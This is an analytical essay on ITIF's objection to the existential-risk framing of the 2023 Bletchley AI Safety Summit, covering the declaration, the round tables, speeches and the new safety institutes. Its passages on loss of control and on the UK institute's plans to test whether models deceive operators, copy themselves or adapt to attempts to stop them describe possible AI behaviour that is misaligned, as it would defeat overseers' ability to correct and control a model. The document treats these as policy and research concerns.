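# ITIF's objection to the existential-risk framing of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

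## ITIF and its view of AI risk before the summit

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a technology policy think tank in Washington. In November 2023 Daniel Castro, then its vice president, published *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration’s Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, a commentary on the AI Safety Summit. The United Kingdom had just hosted the summit, a meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups, at Bletchley Park. Castro argued that Britain had wrongly made the risk of AI destroying humanity a key focus of the meeting, and that the United States had hurt itself by going along. The commentary came out after governments had signed the summit's joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, so it criticises the summit's outcome and advises the hosts of later summits. ITIF had been arguing against fears of an AI apocalypse since at least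 2016.

### ITIF, the Center and their funding

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. ITIF describes its mission as promoting policies that "accelerate innovation and boost productivity", and holds that public policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". When evidence about a new technology is thin, ITIF therefore starts from the presumption that it should be built. It supports some government action, including public research funding, and it traces a regional hubs programme in the CHIPS and Science Act, the US law that subsidises chipmaking, to one of its own proposals. It also publishes praise from senators of both parties, among them the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Todd Young. The claims of influence are ITIF's own, but they show that it writes for the people who draft American technology law.

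The Center for Data Innovation is the part of ITIF that works on data and AI policy. Castro joined ITIF in 2007 and was directing the Center in 2023. He has a master's degree in information security and once audited federal agencies' computer security. He succeeded Atkinson as president of ITIF on 4 May 2026 (ITIF, 2026), so his view of AI risk now has more influence there than it did at the time of the summit.

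ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan. It takes money from corporations, foundations and individuals. As of July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, along with drug companies, telecoms firms, Walmart and a few family foundations. It does not name OpenAI. The list gives no amounts and does not show who donated in 2023, but in a news clip from March of that year, ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’*, the reporter called the Center "an industry group backed by Cisco Systems Inc., eBay Inc. and Google".

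### Existential risk, catastrophic harm and frontier AI

Existential risk covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Catastrophic harm is less severe. An engineered disease that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. A government can accept that AI might cause catastrophes without accepting that it might end the species, and much of the quarrel over Bletchley is about whether people distinguished the two.

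The British government wanted the summit to discuss what it called frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The declaration also included some narrow systems that could cause similar harm. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that met it in 2023 falls far short now.

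Most accounts of how AI could become an existential risk involve a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes a 2014 warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

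In January 2016, ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst anti-technology ideas, to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". They had come first among ten nominees with 27 percent of a public vote. In the announcement by ITIF (2016), Atkinson singled out Hawking and Elon Musk and complained that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which erodes support for research and adoption. That June, a report by ITIF (2016) listed the extermination of humanity among five "myths" about AI and described AI systems as "no different than shovels or tractors".

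ITIF has usually argued both that AI is a tool that will not exterminate anyone and that talk of extinction reduces public funding and goodwill for AI. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, in which case the lost support would be a drawback of a justified warning.

### The pause letter

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its release in late 2022, and the debate over AI risk moved from think tanks to front pages. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable. Two days after Castro's reply, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter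 Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the letter did not seek a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

Castro answered the letter on 29 March in *The Sky Is Not Falling*. He called the letter's comparison of language models with human cloning and eugenics "outrageous and unfounded" and said that the critics had no evidence that advanced models posed an unprecedented existential risk. He argued that a pause would let China gain an advantage and that, for most people, the danger was that AI would arrive too slowly, holding back better healthcare, progress on climate change and efforts to reduce accidents at work and on the roads.

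The point about China was the most awkward for the letter's signatories, because a pause that bound only American labs would have given everyone else extra time. They answered that the pause should be verifiable, but they had no way to bring that about. The point about slow deployment is weaker, because the signatories wanted to stop the training of the next generation of models, and hospitals and factories could have kept adopting GPT-4 during the six months. Castro also closed by contrasting the benefits of AI with the idea that systems will "become self-aware". The signatories were instead worried about systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and a system can be hard to control without being self-aware.

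His complaint about evidence was fair, because in early 2023 the case for existential risk rested mostly on arguments about future systems, with little observed behaviour to support it. But a lack of evidence that GPT-4 was an existential threat was little guide to the risk from its successors, which were the models the letter proposed to delay.

### The tech panic cycle

In May 2023 Castro and Patrick Grady, a policy analyst at the Center, gave the position a theory. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, hold that fears about a new technology follow a predictable course, which they call the tech panic cycle. It has four stages:

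1. Trusting Beginnings. Only inventors and specialists know the tool, and fear is low until "alarmists" start to warn of imagined harms.
2. Rising Panic. The warnings spread through the media, threatened industries join in, and politicians repeat the fears in hearings and draft laws. The stage ends at the "height of hysteria".
3. Deflating Fears. The public uses the tool, likes it and stops listening.
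4. Moving On. The disaster has not come, people mock the old fears, and the alarmists find a new technology to worry about.

Grady and Castro examine printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. Their account of recorded sound begins with Thomas Edison's invention of the phonograph in 1877. Within a year, the *New York Times* was warning that people would no longer dare speak freely at home. Poor sound quality protected live music for a while. As recording improved, some artists began to live off records alone, and the composer John Philip Sousa complained that singing would cease to be a fine accomplishment. Newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for delinquency, suicide and murder, and in 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, unsuccessfully asked the federal radio regulator to limit the playing of records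 on air. By 1942 records filled 55.9 percent of the music time on 796 American radio stations. The union banned its members from recording that year, and a poll found 73 percent of Americans in favour of legal action against it. After a Senate hearing, the union agreed to phase out the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro think the fear subsided at that point, although it returned over disco in the 1970s.

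The Center placed generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music on request, in the Rising Panic stage of the cycle. It had rejected a pause on training AI, but it advised policymakers to "hit pause" on any new law or regulation aimed directly at generative AI until the cycle reached its last stage. It said that any rules that did prove necessary should address actual harms. In ITIF's press release *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, Grady counted new cybersecurity threats, deepfakes and disputes over intellectual property among the real risks.

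Grady and Castro catch some of their contemporaries in plain mistakes, such as a US senator's claim that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself chemistry. Their history is also decent evidence that public alarm is a bad gauge of danger, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular danger is real. All their cases come from creative media, and in all of them the fears faded. Including asbestos or leaded petrol, where early warnings proved right, would have produced a different curve. Critics of novels, records and films also feared a different kind of harm. Damage to morals, taste and jobs comes slowly enough for a society to notice and respond, while loss of control over a very capable system might leave no chance to respond. A record of failed doomsday forecasts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record one that came true.

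The advice to wait is also flawed. Grady and Castro define the last stage by the fact that the feared disaster never arrived, so a government that follows them will regulate only once events have shown the fears to be unfounded. If the fears are sound, that moment never comes. Waiting to act on deepfakes or copyright allows some harm that later law can partly repair, but an irreversible harm has to be prevented before it happens, and the advice to wait rules that out.

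Grady and Castro concede part of this. They write that fears that never came true do not prove "there were no risks in the first place", since society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks. Their own example supports this. The musicians of the 1920s were complaining of unemployment, and the dispute ended in royalties after a Senate committee stepped in, which looks more like a settlement than a panic that faded. Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at ITIF, went further a month after the summit. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) likened fears of "God-like" AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a dangerous black hole, which it did not. But Omaar added that "the absence of catastrophe does not mean that policymakers should ignore potential risks". Experts disagree about artificial general intelligence,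 AI that could match people at most tasks, and policymakers cannot know which side is right. On Omaar's account they therefore have to contend with the possibility, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for a panic to pass.

Grady and Castro also blamed panic on elites who resent wider access, legacy industries, professional critics of technology, and the news media. They said alarm was profitable, citing nearly $15 million in grants to a nonprofit set up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist. On 30 May 2023, people who fit this theory badly issued a warning of their own. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of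 the leading labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

These signatories were building the technology, though they may also have had commercial motives. Grady and Castro had already wondered whether Musk, who founded a rival lab within a month of signing the pause letter, merely wanted to slow the competition. ITIF's own funding doesn't clearly explain its position either, because its donors include Alphabet and Anthropic, and the heads of their AI labs signed the extinction statement. The statement contained no argument or probability, so it did not supply the evidence Castro had asked for, but it made it harder to treat the fear as one held only by outsiders. In the same release, its organisers also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

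### The British white paper

In 2023, ITIF saw the UK's approach to AI as a model of good policy. The UK government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March, the day of Castro's reply to the pause letter. Castro later judged the summit against it. Kir Nuthi, who followed European digital policy for the Center, summarized and assessed the plan in an explainer that April.

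Nuthi explains in *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* that the government proposed no new AI law in the short term and no new AI regulator. Existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route for people to contest harmful decisions. They would regulate the outcomes of particular uses, so a medical diagnosis and a clothing return could fall under different rules even if the same model handled both. Central government would keep a register of AI risks, scan for new ones, and run a "sandbox" where companies could try out products with regulators' advice. The government considered specific rules for large language models premature.

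Nuthi liked the focus on outcomes, the sandbox, the absence of new legislation and the attention to other countries' rules. Her objections were all arguments for even lighter regulation. She said the government presumed that regulation had to be the main driver of safe AI, when reputation and lawsuits already gave companies strong incentives. It also assumed that public trust drives adoption, which the spread of ChatGPT seemed to contradict. She argued that requiring AI systems to explain their decisions could leave Britain with less accurate systems, and that regulators might hold AI to a higher standard than other products because the government had not said which risks were unacceptable. The Center repeated much of this to Britain's competition regulator. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority on AI Foundation Models* (2023) compared an inquiry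 into the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, to an inquiry into search engines in 1996, when AltaVista and Lycos were popular.

Regulating AI by use suits harms that arise from a particular use, such as a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnosis, but it is less suited to a danger in the general-purpose model itself, because no single regulator is responsible for it. Nuthi notes in her explainer that a defect in a foundation model would quickly affect every product built on it. The British government soon began to work on models directly. On 24 April, Nuthi (2023), in *Center for Data Innovation Applauds UK’s Investment in AI Foundation Models Taskforce*, welcomed £100 million for a group of experts on such models and praised its attention to "the real issues", which she identified as safe development and responsible use. On 7 September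 ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating frontier models, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that tracks Parliament. Before the summit, then, the Center objected to restrictions based on speculative fears, but not to public money for AI safety.

### The executive order and the summit

The UK government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, giving ITIF almost five months to object to its theme before it opened on 1 November. Only one ITIF text from before the opening is known to mention the summit, and it does so in a single sentence. The Center published that text, Omaar's *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction*, on 30 October to welcome the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that day. Omaar approved of the order's guidance that companies follow the risk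 management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, watermark AI-generated content, and make red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, part of testing. Omaar wrote that many of those gathering in Britain for the summit should pay attention to the United States, which was emerging as a world leader in governing AI.

Omaar's reservations were practical. The order called for standards on red teaming, screening orders for synthetic biological material and detecting AI-generated content before researchers had worked out how to do these things well. Castro was less enthusiastic, telling *Politico* that there was a "huge gap between goals and reality" throughout the order. ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023) reproduces the remark. Neither Omaar nor Castro mentioned existential risk. Two days before Bletchley, ITIF wanted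 the summit to provide an audience for American standards.

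## What the summit discussed and what the Bletchley Declaration says

The British government had planned the summit around the dangers of the most capable AI models. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction to the event, defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether to individuals or to the whole world. It then narrowed the summit to two kinds of risk: misuse, such as using AI to carry out a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

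Officials wrote that they did not want to play down misinformation, bias or mass automation. They thought that national policies and existing international work, such as that at the OECD and the Council of Europe, would deal with those problems better than the summit would. Britain's national policy was the white paper ITIF had liked, so Britain still planned to regulate AI by use, and the summit added to that plan.

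### The round tables

The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) began with four round tables on risk, in this order:

1. Misuse of frontier AI, including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, was in the chair.
2. Unpredictable advances, meaning sudden leaps in ability as developers scale up their models. The chair was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
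3. Loss of control, including whether very advanced AI could escape human oversight at all. The chair was Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister.
4. The integration of frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. The chair was Marietje Schaake of the Stanford Cyber Policy Institute.

One of the first four round tables covered loss of control, and another covered harm to society. A third, on unpredictable advances, was relevant to both misuse and loss of control, since a model with unexpected skills could help an attacker or evade its supervisors. In the afternoon, four more round tables discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

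The UK government published the conclusions the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), as a record of the discussion and not as British policy. Participants in the misuse roundtable concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Those in the second roundtable expected developers to keep being surprised by their own models, and noted that nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous.

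Participants in the loss-of-control roundtable considered the AI of 2023 fairly easy to control, because it needed human prompts, usually failed at long-term planning and could do little in the physical world. They agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and they did not know whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. But they thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and they raised the possibility of restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause.

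Participants at the fourth table used the word "existential" much more freely, concluding that known frontier AI already posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They therefore made a stronger claim about present harms than other participants made about loss of control, though it concerned the survival of institutions and rights rather than of the human species.

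The agenda still leaned towards severe risks. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". They disagreed about priorities, and many wanted governments to tackle present harms at the same time. A week later, Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped prepare the summit as one of the prime minister's two representatives, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had focused on safety and "in particular on catastrophic risk" (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

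Clifford nevertheless counted bias as a safety risk. He told the MPs about a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class. He said the summit left big questions open, including how far safety should include bias and unequal economic effects.

### The guests

About 150 people attended. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 46 entries for academia and civil society. They include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the pause letter and the extinction statement respectively, and the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which focus on the harm AI already does. The list also includes two Washington think tanks, Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment, but not ITIF or the Center for Data Innovation. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic,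 Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Palantir and Tencent.

Some people who cared most about present harms were unhappy with these arrangements. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reports in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil society groups in town for the summit met separately at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley. Perrigo's (2023) article in *Time*, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, quotes Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now, who saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Kak also thought that the organisers had widened the scope late in the process to include nearer-term risks, and she welcomed the change. If so, they did it at least two weeks before the opening, because the programme of 16 October already included the table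 on society.

### The text of the declaration

Governments agreed the declaration before the round tables met, so it does not reflect the discussions at Bletchley. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, noted in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* that it came out on the first morning. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

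*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has ten paragraphs. In the first two, the signatories describe the good that AI could do in health, education, science, clean energy and other fields. They turn to risk in the third, beginning with everyday uses of AI in areas such as housing, employment and justice. They say that human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection need attention, and they warn of manipulated or deceptive content. They call all of these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

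The declaration's fourth paragraph addresses frontier AI. The signatories expect substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what people want it to. The signatories are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. They see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from these models' most significant capabilities. The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" only there, and it does not use "existential" or "extinction".

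Their absence matters, but it doesn't show that the signatories had dismissed extinction. "Catastrophic" can cover extinction, and "issues of control" describes the mechanism behind most extinction scenarios. Governments could sign the sentence whether they feared extinction or thought the idea absurd. Clifford told the MPs that the negotiators had to keep the text "relatively high-level", which is unsurprising because both the United States and China had to accept it.

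The declaration's fifth paragraph is close to ITIF's position. In it, the signatories recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that maximises benefits and takes account of risks. They allow each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Later they say that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

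### What the signatories undertook

The signatories set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and developing risk-based policies in their own countries, including safety tests and more public-sector expertise. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. South Korea and France had agreed to host the next summits.

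These commitments are almost entirely about frontier AI. The declaration's third paragraph uses strong language about bias and privacy, but the declaration sets out no comparable programme of work on them and only welcomes what other bodies were doing. This is better evidence of a tilt towards frontier risk than any of the declaration's wording. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), emphasised frontier risk even more. It quoted the warning of catastrophic harm but gave present harms one short sentence, in which countries "also noted" risks such as bias and privacy. It omitted that the signatories considered those risks critically important and urgent.

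The declaration is not binding. When an MP asked whether it was, Clifford replied that it was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. It contains no penalties, no limits on training and no deadline for national policies. In their Associated Press report, *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence*, Chan and Lawless (2023) called the agreement an achievement but noted that it was light on detail and did not propose a way to regulate AI development.

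Two further agreements followed on 2 November. All the countries present backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement. A smaller group endorsed a plan to test new models before release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group consisted of ten governments, the European Union and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not in the group. Clifford explained that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it.

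The testing plan went further than the declaration because it set out something specific for companies to do. It was also voluntary, and Clifford conceded that in theory the parties could "walk away from it tomorrow". Perrigo found it hard to tell how much of the plan was new. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain early or priority access in June, and the prime minister did not explain how the new agreement differed.

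### Sunak, Donelan and Harris

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did more to connect the summit with extinction than the declaration did. On 26 October, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began his list of dangers with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He then raised the possibility that humanity could "lose control of AI completely", which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He also read out the extinction statement in full.

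Sunak immediately qualified the warning. He said people did not need to lose sleep over this risk "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting because the consequences would be extremely serious, however unlikely they were, and because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the state to learn to test models first. ITIF could have objected to his choice of quotation, but his conclusion about regulation was close to its own.

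Quartz reported that at Bletchley Sunak again warned against being "alarmist" but maintained that there was a case for believing AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. His closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), described discussions that ranged from bias and misinformation, through misuse, to a complete loss of control. Afterwards he held a public conversation with Elon Musk. Frank thought both the conversation and the summit had pushed long-term risks to the front of the debate.

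Donelan was more guarded. In her opening remarks, she said that some of the risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". She quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley, on the occasional value of taking science fiction seriously, but she wanted to move the discussion from the speculative towards "the scientific and the empirical". Perrigo quotes her as saying at a Google DeepMind reception the night before that the biggest risk was missing out on the benefits of AI, and that if "we actually terrify people too much", the health service and the transport network would not adopt it. ITIF had been making this argument since 2016.

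Vice President Kamala Harris gave the American view at the US Embassy in London on 1 November. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that existential threats from AI were "without question" profound and demanded global action. Her examples were cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She did not mention loss of control.

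She then argued that governments also had to act on harms that people were already suffering, which to many of them "also feel existential". Her examples were an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and institutions.

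This use of "existential" blurs the distinction between a threat to humanity and a disaster in one person's life. She could make her point about priorities without the word, because a government can prepare for engineered pandemics and also stop the police from relying on faulty software. She also wanted more regulation than Sunak did, calling for legislation and warning that, without strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before public safety. The United States endorsed concern about existential threats but also publicly asked its host to take a broader view.

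### The two safety institutes

Sunak had announced a British AI safety institute in his speech of 26 October, and the government launched it on 2 November as a permanent successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's first evaluations were to cover abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, researchers would look for signs that a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt to attempts to stop it. The work on society would include bias, privacy and psychological harm.

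The institute had no power to regulate, and it would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one. Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, told the MPs that companies should not be left to assess themselves, and that the government would maintain the taskforce's level of funding until the end of the decade.

Harris announced an American counterpart in her London speech. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) assigned it to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, to provide places where researchers could study both emerging risks and "known impacts", and to work with the British institute. The department put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose risk management framework Omaar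 had recommended to companies two days earlier. Both governments have since renamed their institutes.

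## Castro's case against the declaration

Castro finished his commentary, *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon*, in November 2023, at the end of the summit or soon afterwards. He writes about the meeting in the past tense and mentions Sunak's conversation with Musk, which DatacenterDynamics listed as the closing event of the second day.

### From "catastrophic" to "existential"

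Castro opens by quoting the declaration's sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm". He then accuses the signatories of having decided to "legitimize the belief that AI presents an existential risk". The declaration does not use the word "existential", and Castro does not explain why he treats "catastrophic" as meaning that. By contrast, an Effective Altruism Forum reader who was worried about extinction and wanted strong wording gave the text a "B+", noting in a comment collected under *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* that it stopped short of "directly alluding to AI takeover".

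Others read the declaration as Castro did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global AI Leadership on Display in the UK and US* also described it as outlining measures "to tackle existential risks". Chace, in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI Safety*, welcomed the focus on existential risk that Castro deplored. "The taboo is broken," he wrote, because many political leaders had now spoken publicly of AI as a possible existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observe that Yoshua Bengio had used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as apparent synonyms, and that critics of the summit were no more careful with their terms. Castro's charge fits the speeches around the summit, where Sunak read out the extinction statement, better than it fits the declaration itself.

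Castro reports that many top AI researchers reject doomsday scenarios about superintelligence as "entirely speculative", but he doesn't discuss cybersecurity or biotechnology, which especially concerned the signatories. The evidence of risk in those areas was less speculative. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers got an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. A government could accept everything Castro wrote about superintelligence and still have good reason to sign the declaration.

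Castro was right that experts disagreed about existential risk, and he thought governments should therefore not endorse the concern. But even a minister who thought the sceptics nine times as likely to be right as the worried experts would be accepting a one in ten chance that the danger was real, which is easily enough to justify finding out more. Disagreement among experts is a reason to avoid confident dismissal as well as confident alarm. Much of what the signatories undertook was research and testing, which would be useful whichever group was right. Donelan told the delegates that there was a "significant debate" about whether, how and when the risks would materialise, and that they had a responsibility to prevent them regardless.

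Castro reports that Donelan compared advances in AI to the discovery of the ozone hole and called for a similar effort to "effectively tackle an existential problem". She did make the comparison, but the existential problem in her speech was the ozone hole, and she did not describe AI that way. She cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible, as proof that governments could deal with a risk to whole societies, then asked how later generations would judge the response to frontier AI. Castro also says unpredictable leaps in AI and loss of control were "at the top of the agenda", although misuse came first in the programme.

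### Castro's quotation of Harris

The United States surprised Castro more than Britain did. He credits Sunak with acknowledging that some experts expected the danger would never arise, and says that Harris offered no such caveat when she warned that the "existential threats of AI…could endanger the very existence of humanity".

In the full sentence, from the White House transcript *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris began with her examples of cyberattacks and biological weapons and said that these threats "are often referred to as" existential because "of course" they could endanger humanity's existence. Castro's shortened version omits the examples and her remark that she was repeating a common label, so a reader would probably assume that she meant superintelligent machines.

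Castro still has a point. Her "of course" is an endorsement, and she did not indicate how likely any of this was. She also moved from millions of deaths to the end of humanity within one sentence, just as he moved from "catastrophic" to "existential".

Castro weakens his case more by leaving out what Harris said next. He writes that the United States squandered its opportunity by "equating conversations about AI safety with speculative concerns about existential risks". But Harris went straight on to discuss existing harms and argued that AI safety must cover those as well, rejecting the equation he attributes to her government. He also places her speech "at the summit", but she gave it at the embassy in London, the day before she joined the meeting at Bletchley Park.

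### Effective altruist money

Castro attributes the spread of the fear of superintelligence to the effective altruism movement, which he says "poured funding" into groups that promoted it. The movement encourages people to give their money and time where they will do the most good, and some of its members regard reducing long-term risks from AI as among the best uses of both. Castro says that the Center for AI Safety received millions from FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, and that Musk funded the Future of Life Institute. The second example doesn't fit very well, since Musk's money is not the movement's.

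Donations can help explain why the public often hears an argument, but they can't show that the argument is wrong. Many signatories of the extinction statement did not depend on this money, and the timing suggests a simpler cause for the growing concern. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT increased interest and investment in generative AI, which in turn increased concern about existential risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check their reasoning but not to reject it. The same applies to ITIF, whose donors include several of the companies that frontier rules would affect.

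Funding matters more when an audience has to take a claim on trust. A politician who cannot assess an argument about superintelligence has to rely on the people making it, and may reasonably ask who pays them. The politician should ask the same about the sceptics, but Castro asks it of only one side.

### Britain's reasons for choosing the theme

In Castro's account, Britain wanted a leading role in governing AI but had far less to offer than the United States, China or the EU, whose markets, workforces and capital "dwarf Britain's medium-sized economy". Britain therefore took an "expedient but misguided path" and made preventing existential risk its speciality. He would have preferred it to use its research strength and diplomatic influence to support the white paper.

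The motive is plausible, and people who liked the summit noticed it too. In *After the Summit*, a University of Southampton position paper, Hawes and Hall (2023) expected Britain to gain expertise and investment from having a global centre for AI safety. Chace repeats a less flattering theory from Labour Party members, that Sunak was looking for his next job. But a government can have selfish reasons for choosing a worthwhile subject. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* concludes that the meeting moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping".

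Castro's premise about Britain's size also makes his alternative look less promising. A medium-sized economy would have struggled to persuade larger ones to adopt its approach to regulation when they were writing their own rules. Britain had less competition on long-term risk, since Hawes and Hall saw no sign that any other forum was about to organise international work on it. Britain also did not have to choose between the two, because the white paper remained its domestic policy.

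### What the United States had to lose

Castro's best argument from national interest is that the United States had the most to lose, because the "vast majority" of the signatories had no frontier AI companies for future rules to affect. Countries without such companies can benefit from the protection of regulation while companies elsewhere pay to comply.

Castro was anticipating rules that did not yet exist. The declaration was not binding, and it let each country classify risks in its own way, so it gave foreign governments no new power over American companies. They could already regulate products sold in their own markets.

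The concentration of AI companies in the United States also supports the opposite conclusion. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would spread beyond the country whose company had trained the model, so countries without AI companies had a stake in the safety of American models but little influence over it. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, attributed the special responsibility for frontier safety to both the companies and the governments of the countries where they are based. On this view, the United States, which had the most at stake in the negotiations, also bore the most responsibility.

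### Support for funding and adoption

Castro's main prediction is that calling AI an existential threat will "seriously undermine support" for deploying and adopting it. He asks why policymakers would fund advances that might bring a global catastrophe closer. He thinks the declaration gave only "lip service" to the benefits of AI, and points out that world leaders had held no comparable summit on using it to improve health, education or sustainability.

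He offers no evidence for the prediction, and there are reasons to doubt it. Governments have often paid for dangerous technologies because they feared that a rival would get them first. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday stories attract investment, weaken calls for regulation and encourage nations to race. Castro and the *Nature* editors agreed that such talk does harm, but they predicted opposite effects on spending. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that it had increased investment, and noted that funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Most of that growth probably had more to do with ChatGPT than with views about extinction.

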